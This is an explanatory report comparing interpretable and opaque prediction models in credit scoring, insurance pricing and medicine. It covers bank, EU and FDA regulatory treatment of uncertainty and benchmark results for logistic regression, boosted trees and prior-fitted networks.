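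In other ways, the 2026 guidance makes opaque models easier to defend. When a bank can't assess a model's theoretical construction, the agencies accept interpretability measures or a comparison with other models as more practical evidence that the design is sound. A bank could compare a network with its old scorecard and review the cases where their predictions differ. The guidance covers networks that predict default, but not generative or agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing. It therefore excludes language models that read loan applications, although the agencies still expect banks to control such tools.

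The new guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

### European credit rules

European capital rules treat uncertainty more explicitly. Some banks may use their own estimates of default risk to calculate how much capital they must hold. Article 179 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to add a *margin of conservatism* to their estimates. The margin must reflect the expected range of estimation errors and be larger where data or methods are less satisfactory. The European Banking Authority's 2017 guidelines on these estimates list three sources of error: known defects in the data or method, changes such as looser lending standards, and general estimation error.

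Suppose a bank adds one standard error to its estimated default rate to cover general estimation error. If 20 of 1,000 independent loans default, the estimate rises from 2% to 2.4%. If 2 of 100 default, it rises from 2% to 3.4%. The bank with less data has to hold more capital, which is what someone who fears large losses would want. Better data and methods can reduce this margin, but making a model simpler doesn't in itself reduce it. A network with well-documented errors could in principle need a smaller margin than a badly maintained scorecard.

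The EU's AI Act is meant more to protect applicants than to limit banks' losses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses, and William Fry, a law firm, adds risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The duties for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities among the reasons. Despite the postponement, ISACA, an association of IT auditors, is urging lenders to test their scoring for bias now because retraining takes months, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr*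 (2026).

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system that calculates capital for a portfolio of loans is typically outside the AI Act's high-risk category, provided the bank doesn't also intend it for judging individual borrowers (DLA Piper, *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems*, 2026). So in Europe the explicit margin for uncertainty applies to the capital model, while the high-risk duties apply to the model that decides who gets a loan.

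DLA Piper also reports that financial firms still find it hard to decide which of their existing systems count as AI. If a plain scorecard does not count, lenders will have another reason to keep it. But no general law requires a simple model. Kanziga and colleagues reviewed data-protection laws in the EU, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and found no specific standard of interpretability for credit decisions.

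### Insurance prices

Insurers might seem the best candidates for a sector that chose its models for their treatment of uncertainty, since credibility theory gave them a Bayesian way of weighing a client's record a century ago. Yet the usual tool for pricing car and home insurance is the *generalised linear model*, or GLM, which insurers generally fit by maximum likelihood. With a logarithmic scale it becomes a table of multipliers:

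$$\text{expected cost}=e^{\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\dots}=\text{base}\times m_1\times m_2\times\dots$$

If the base is $500 and the multipliers are 1.4 for a young driver, 1.2 for living in a city and 0.9 for having a garage, the expected cost is $756. Actuaries often fit one such model to the number of claims and another to their average size, and multiply the results.

The table is easy to program, compare with last year's and show to a regulator. American states require that rates not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and many require insurers to file their rates for review. The NAIC's 2020 paper on how regulators should review predictive models focuses on GLMs. Insurers that file a more complex model can expect more questions, so they have a strong motive to keep using GLMs.

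Actuaries make modest use of uncertainty here. The software reports a standard error for each coefficient, which they use to decide whether to keep a factor. If the multiplier of 1.4 has a 95% interval from 0.9 to 2.2, an actuary may drop it, which sets it to 1, or keep it at 1.4. Credibility theory would choose a value in between, depending on the amount of data. Some insurers combine credibility theory with GLMs, but an ordinary GLM applies the full estimated multiplier even to a group with little data. It also prices only the average claim, so the insurer needs separate models to estimate how much capital a bad year would require.

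### Clinical trials

Medicine has taken uncertainty most seriously in approving drugs, and for decades the main standard there was frequentist. In a conventional trial, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) almost always expects a chance of at most 2.5% that an ineffective drug will appear to work. In January 2026 it published a draft on when companies may base their main conclusion on Bayesian analysis instead. In the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a typical criterion for success is

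$$P(d>a\mid\text{data})>c,$$

where $d$ is the size of the drug's effect, $a$ is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and $c$ is the required probability.

With a very vague prior, $a=0$ and $c=0.975$, this is practically the same as the conventional test in a simple trial, but an informative prior makes the two differ. For example, an earlier trial of the same size might have found an effect of 2, with effects measured in standard errors of the new trial. If that result is used as the prior and the new trial finds an effect of $\hat d$, the posterior has a mean of $(2+\hat d)/2$ and a standard deviation of 0.71. The drug then passes if $\hat d$ exceeds 0.77, instead of 1.96 without the earlier trial. If the drug does not work, $\hat d$ will exceed 0.77 by chance 22% of the time.

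The company could bring the error rate back to 2.5% by raising $c$ to 0.997. But the drug would then need an effect of 1.96 in the new trial, the same as if there had been no earlier trial. So the two meanings of "principled" conflict in this example, because a company can't both benefit from the earlier results and keep the conventional error rate.

The FDA's draft allows either choice. Calibrating to the 2.5% rate suits trials that use Bayesian methods mainly to adapt the design as results arrive, or that start from a vague prior. When the prior accurately summarises earlier evidence, the FDA may agree to judge the posterior probability directly. It then wants to know how often a positive conclusion would be right under a range of plausible priors, including pessimistic ones. According to Berry Consultants, a firm that designs such trials, most Bayesian trials at the FDA so far have met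 the usual error rate. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that the industry group BIO has asked the agency to clarify when it expects calibration.

The FDA asks companies to choose the prior before the trial, justify it in full and show how much it influences the result. Companies that borrow from earlier data must make a strong case that those data are relevant, and comparing the results with those from a vague prior often helps to show how much the conclusion depends on the borrowed data. Companies may also use a sceptical prior, which gives large benefits a low probability, for example when similar drugs have failed. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that the central message is the need to justify Bayesian methods, not merely that the FDA permits them.

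The main analysis for Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections that the FDA approved in 2022, used Bayesian methods to combine a late-stage trial with an earlier one. The FDA expects these methods to be especially useful for rare diseases and for children, where there are few patients to study.

Here a risk-averse institution does choose statistical methods for their treatment of uncertainty. But these models estimate a few quantities, usually from randomised trials, where doctors' choices of treatment can't produce an asthma effect. They tell us little about why a hospital would choose one model over another to predict an individual patient's risk.

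### Replace the black box or test it?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that explanations added afterwards cannot solve the problem of opaque models. A simple explanation that matched a network's output in every case could replace the network, while one that matches in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%. A lender using such an explanation for 1,000 refusals would send about 100 applicants reasons from a simple model that would have approved them, without knowing which 100. Rudin would rule out black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well, and expects that one often exists when the data are tables of meaningful inputs such as income and age.

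The argument about explanations is convincing for adverse-action notices, where the stated reason has to be true, but weaker for finding errors. With an explanation that is right 90% of the time, the pneumonia researchers might still have noticed the problem with asthma and could then have checked it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) answers the general demand for explanations by arguing that careful tests of accuracy matter more than an account of how a model reaches its answer. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium. Medicine also has a long record of plausible explanations that turned out to be false. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) shares Rudin's distrust of explanations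 added afterwards, but like London it recommends thorough validation.

Whether a test can justify an opaque model depends on what the test measures. A randomised trial of aspirin compares people who took it with people who didn't, which is the choice a doctor faces. The pneumonia network was tested on records where asthmatic patients had received intensive care. It ranked patients well, but no amount of such testing would have revealed the danger of sending asthmatic patients home. A trial in which doctors acted on its predictions could have revealed the danger, but patients might have died. When a realistic test is that dangerous, there is a strong case for a model that experts can read and correct beforehand.

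A lender can run a realistic test much more cheaply by approving a random sample of the applicants whom the network would refuse and seeing how many repay. If 6% of them default, each $10,000 loan loses $224 on average, so 200 loans would cost about $45,000. The test would supply the repayment data missing because of past refusals, at least for current economic conditions. The lender would still have to give the other refused applicants specific and accurate reasons.

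## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up?

A bank that keeps its scorecard avoids the cost of testing a network, but it may go on lending to people it would refuse if it used a better model. Researchers usually measure this disadvantage with the *area under the curve* (AUC), another name for the AUROC.

### What the AUC measures

For loans, the AUC is the chance that a random defaulter has a higher stated risk than a random borrower who repays, with ties counting as half:

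$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_{+}>s_{-})+\tfrac12\,P(s_{+}=s_{-})$$

Here $s_{+}$ is the defaulter's stated risk and $s_{-}$ the other borrower's.

Models A and B, the two calibrated models for 1,000 loan applicants, have very different AUCs. Model A gives everyone the base rate, so every pair is a tie and its AUC is 0.5. Model B gives 8% to 200 applicants and 0.5% to the rest. Of the 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of a defaulter and a good borrower, it ranks the defaulter higher in 12,736 and ties in 6,128. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is 15,800/19,600, or 0.81. The curve in the name plots the share of defaulters refused against the share of good borrowers refused as the cut-off for refusal moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability above.

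AUC depends only on the order of the estimated risks. If all of Model B's estimates were divided by four, they would fall to 2% and 0.125%, and its AUC would still be 0.81. But every applicant's estimated risk would then be below the lender's break-even point of just under 4%, so the lender would accept them all and earn $192,000 instead of $278,400.

A higher AUC can also leave profit unchanged when the probabilities are right. Suppose a third model splits Model B's 200 risky applicants into 100 with a risk of 11% and 100 with a risk of 5%. The AUC rises from 0.806 to 0.821, but the lender still refuses both groups and earns the same $278,400.

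### Credit scoring before 2025

Early comparisons of credit models were weak. Lessmann, Seow and colleagues found that earlier studies had used about two data sets on average, most of them small, and that none had reported the Brier score (*Benchmarking State of the Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring*, 2015). They compared 41 methods on eight data sets, using six performance measures. Logistic regression had an average rank of 19.3, where 1 is best, and a simple neural network was hardly better at 18.8. Random forests had an average rank of 14.8. The best method, at 8.8, averaged the predictions of a selection from hundreds of different models.

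The choice of measure made a large difference. The neural network ranked ahead of logistic regression on AUC (16.2 against 20.1) but well behind it on the Brier score (27.5 against 13.3), even though the researchers had recalibrated the methods first.

In 2021 Gunnarsson and colleagues tested whether deeper networks do better, and found little evidence that they do. Across ten data sets and ten methods, boosted trees had the best average rank, 2.5. A network with one hidden layer came second at 3.1, logistic regression averaged 3.9, and a network with five hidden layers averaged 5.1. The researchers estimated only about a 58% probability that boosted trees beat logistic regression by more than 0.01 in AUC. None of the data sets had more than 27 inputs, so a deep network had few complicated patterns to find.

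### The 2026 benchmark

Baesens and colleagues tested 33 methods on 14 data sets, which ranged from 1,000 to 532,428 loans and had default rates between 6.7% and 40%. They split each data set into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. They tuned the conventional methods to each data set but used standard settings for the prior-fitted networks, which read a table of past loans and need no further training.

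| Method | AUC | Brier score | Cross-entropy | Average stated default rate minus actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 0.144 | 0.446 | −0.08 points |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.750 | 0.133 | 0.414 | +1.27 points |
| TabICLv2 (prior-fitted network) | 0.760 | 0.127 | 0.393 | −0.68 points |
| TabPFN-3 (prior-fitted network) | 0.764 | 0.125 | 0.389 | −1.42 points |

Most of each Brier score comes from randomness that no model could remove, which makes the scores look close together. Always predicting a data set's own default rate would have scored about 0.163 on average. Logistic regression improves on that by 0.019 and TabPFN-3 by 0.038, twice as much.

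Other networks ranked borrowers well but gave poor probability estimates. The first version of TabICL had an AUC of 0.753, higher than CatBoost's, but its Brier score of 0.157 was worse than logistic regression's. RealMLP, an ordinary network trained on the loans, had an AUC of 0.742, but its Brier score of 0.165 was worse than the score from predicting the base rate for every borrower.

TabPFN-3 has a milder form of this problem. It understated the average default rate on all 14 data sets. That does little harm if a lender only wants to rank applicants, but it matters when the lender decides how much capital to set aside. Recalibration on held-out loans should help, although Baesens and colleagues say researchers still need to test how well it works when there are few defaults.

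TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than logistic regression on all 14 data sets and than CatBoost on 13. In a Bayesian comparison, the probability that its AUC advantage exceeds 0.01 was 87% against logistic regression and 57% against CatBoost. Related models were less dependable. TabICLv2 ranked 29th of the 33 methods on one data set, and the original TabPFN had an average AUC of 0.703, below logistic regression. T2G-Former, the best deep network trained on the loan data itself, roughly tied with CatBoost, so ordinary deep learning no longer trails boosted trees here.

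Baesens and colleagues also shrank the larger data sets and, in a separate test, deleted defaulters to make defaults rarer:

| Condition | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 loans | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| 15% of loans default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| 0.25% of loans default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

They conclude that the new networks help most when data are scarce or defaults are rare, which is true in comparison with boosted trees. But the networks' advantage over logistic regression shrinks from 0.067 to 0.029 as defaults become rarer, because a simple model gives up less accuracy when there are few defaults to learn from. Deleting defaulters from a large portfolio also doesn't reproduce a bank whose borrowers are unusually safe.

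The gap is wider when predicting what share of a loan the bank will lose after a borrower defaults. In a benchmark of 27 methods on seven data sets, linear regression explained 34% of the variation in losses, CatBoost 49% and TabPFN-3 54%. On a $10,000 loan, the average error would be about $2,130 with linear regression and $1,550 with TabPFN-3. Losses tend to cluster near zero and near the full amount, which a straight line fits badly. Many specialists therefore recommend models with several stages. The benchmark did not include these, so a better simple model might close part of the gap.

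The logistic regression in the benchmark was also simpler than a bank's scorecard. It modelled the effect of each numerical input as a straight line, whereas scorecard builders sort inputs into bins, which can capture a curve. The benchmark may therefore exaggerate how much accuracy interpretable models give up, but binning doesn't always help much. On Taiwanese credit-card data, Kanziga and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to binned inputs, and its AUC was still 0.056 below that of boosted trees.

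A more serious limitation is that the main test did not reserve the latest loans for testing, so it can't show which model would perform best in a recession. Kiefer and Mayock found that random forests typically did worse than logistic regression on mortgages from later years.

### What the difference is worth

An AUC can be turned into money with a few assumptions. Suppose that 2% of applicants would default, that the scores of defaulters and of other applicants follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the stated probabilities are right. The lender again earns $400 on a good loan, loses $10,000 on a bad one, and refuses anyone above the break-even risk. With the average AUCs from the 2026 benchmark, the expected profit on 1,000 applicants is:

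| Model | AUC | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everyone | 0.5 | $192,000 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | $216,000 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | $227,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | $233,000 |
| TabPFN-3, if it halved everyone's odds of default | 0.764 | $220,000 |

Replacing logistic regression with TabPFN-3 would gain a lender about $17 per applicant. That is $17 million a year for a lender with a million applicants a year, but $33,000 for one with 2,000, which might not pay for the validation. The gain also depends on calibration. As the last row shows, a network whose predicted odds were half the true odds would lose about three quarters of its advantage with no change in its AUC. These figures also depend on AUCs measured mostly on riskier portfolios holding for one with 2% defaults.

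Lessmann and colleagues estimated the value of better models from the mistakes in their tests. They assumed that a missed default costs between 2 and 50 times as much as wrongly refusing a borrower, and averaged over that range. Compared with logistic regression, the neural network cut the cost of errors by 3.4%, the winning ensemble by 4.8% and random forests by 5.7%. The ensemble was the most accurate method, but random forests saved more once a missed default cost about eleven times as much as a wrong refusal.

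Their formula adds the two error rates without allowing for how few applicants default, so the percentages don't apply directly to a lender with a 2% default rate. Still, the table above implies similar savings, about 6% for CatBoost and 9% for TabPFN-3.

### Additive models and short scorecards

Logistic regression is the simplest interpretable model, so a lender who wants a readable model has to give up at most the difference in accuracy between it and the best network. A generalised additive model can do much better than logistic regression because it fits curves. Suppose a lender has 300 applicants with almost no debt, 300 with moderate debt and 300 with heavy debt, at evenly spaced debt ratios. The first group has no credit history and the third is overstretched, so both have a default risk of 6%, while the middle group's risk is 1%. The best straight line is flat and gives everyone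 a risk of 4.3%, so the lender refuses them all. A curve can dip in the middle, which lets the lender accept only that group and earn $88,800.

The additive model fails where the effect of one input depends on another, for example if a recent change of job is harmless for most people but dangerous for those with large debts. Modellers can add a term for that pair of inputs and still draw it as a coloured grid. Boosted trees and networks can also find patterns that involve five or ten inputs at once, which nobody could read from a graph. The accuracy lost by using an additive model therefore depends on how important such patterns are.

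On the pneumonia records, Caruana and colleagues' 2015 additive model, which included some pairwise interactions, had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.85 for random forests and boosted trees and 0.84 for logistic regression. For credit, Baesens and colleagues cite work on additive models among studies in which interpretable methods often lose little accuracy. But their own benchmark has no additive model among its 33 methods, so it can't show how much of the 0.05 gap between logistic regression and TabPFN-3 such a model would close.

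A *sparse scorecard* goes the other way and limits the model to a handful of inputs with whole-number points, so that a doctor or loan officer can add up the score by hand. The obvious way to build one is to fit a logistic regression and round the coefficients, but this can go wrong. Suppose three warning signs each have a coefficient of 0.4. All three round to zero, although someone with all of them has 3.3 times the odds of default. Newer methods search the whole-number scorecards directly for the one that fits best, with a penalty for each input used:

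$$\min_{w}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\!\left(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot x_i}\right)+\lambda\,\lVert w\rVert_0$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a default and −1 for repayment, $w$ contains only whole numbers, and $\lVert w\rVert_0$ is the number of inputs that are given points. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter scorecard.

Rudin's 2019 article describes a model with just three rules, based on age, sex and earlier offences, that predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. Re-arrest is hard to predict by any method, though, so this doesn't show that three rules would be enough for a loan portfolio with hundreds of useful inputs.

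A hybrid model can recover the accuracy but not all of the interpretability. When Kanziga and colleagues added boosted trees to their scorecard for the Taiwanese data, the combined model matched boosted trees alone, with an AUC of 0.776. But the scorecard accounted for at least 90% of the prediction for only 6.3% of borrowers.

### Clinical prediction

Christodoulou and colleagues' 2019 review of 71 studies is the standard reference in medicine. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) summarise its main result in *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*. In 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, machine learning had no advantage over logistic regression in AUC. The review had little evidence on performance beyond AUC, because 56 of the 71 studies did not report calibration and only one examined whether the model would lead to better decisions.

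Hu and colleagues attribute the result to the data. A typical clinical dataset has few patients, noisy measurements and a short list of inputs that doctors already know to be relevant and whose effects are close to linear. Flexible methods need more data to be stable. In one study they cite, random forests could need more than 20 times as many events per input as logistic regression. Many logistic regressions are unreliable too. In a 2023 review, 73% of the logistic regressions had fewer patients than the recommended minimum, so a new sample from the same hospital could have produced quite different risk estimates for the same person.

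More recent reviews give a similar impression. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* covers models that predict when reopening a blocked brain artery will not help a stroke patient. Regression models had an average AUC of 0.83 (range 0.78 to 0.87), and machine learning models averaged 0.81 (range 0.65 to 0.98). The models came from different studies with different patients, so the averages can't be compared fairly. The highest machine learning AUC may be a chance result, which a small study can easily report if it tries many flexible models.

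Few researchers test their models on patients from elsewhere. Of the 14 studies in *Machine learning-based risk predictive models for depression in patients with diabetes*, which report AUCs of up to 0.98, only two did.

The 2019 review predates the prior-fitted networks, so its conclusion may not hold for them. They did well with 750 loans, where boosted trees had almost no advantage over logistic regression, and many clinical datasets are about that size. It is not yet clear whether they would do as well on patient data, and a useful comparison would have to report both calibration and AUC.

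### Images, text and transactions

A scorecard works because each column of a table means the same thing in every row, which is not true of the pixels in a chest X-ray. A tumour ten pixels further to the left changes a different set of inputs, so a logistic regression on pixels would have to learn it separately at each position. Even if this worked, a list of a million pixel weights would be unreadable. Neural networks learn features that they can detect anywhere in the image, and Hu and colleagues accept that networks are clearly superior for medical images and text.

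Lenders hold some data of this kind. Hjelkrem, de Lange and Nesset scored applicants using only 90 days of bank transactions (*An end-to-end deep learning approach to credit scoring using CNN + XGBoost*). Traditional regression performed poorly, while machine learning gave satisfactory results. Kriebel and Stitz (2022) studied text that borrowers had written for a peer-to-peer lending site (*Credit Default Prediction from User-Generated Text in Peer-to-Peer Lending Using Deep Learning*). They found that even short passages improved predictions, and that deep learning used them better than other methods in almost all cases. Simple networks that average the numerical codes of the words did about as well as large language models of the time, and word counts also captured much of the information.

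That last result suggests a compromise. A lender can turn transactions into a few columns, such as the number of days overdrawn or the share of income spent on gambling, and put those in a scorecard. Somebody has to think of the columns first, and the scorecard would miss whatever they leave out. For X-rays, no similar list of columns comes close to replacing the image.

### The gap by type of data

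Interpretable models are therefore clearly less accurate on images, and usually less accurate on free text and raw transactions. They are also less accurate on large tables of loans, but the difference is moderate. Logistic regression has an AUC about 0.05 lower than the best network, and the gap is probably smaller for a good additive model. On clinical tables, the reviews have found no average loss of accuracy.

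The accuracy gap between interpretable and opaque models has changed most since 2025 on small tables. With 750 loans, CatBoost's advantage over logistic regression was only 0.004, so a lender with a new product had almost no reason to accept an opaque model. TabPFN-3's advantage is 0.027. On large tables, boosted trees already accounted for 0.035 of the 0.05 gap.
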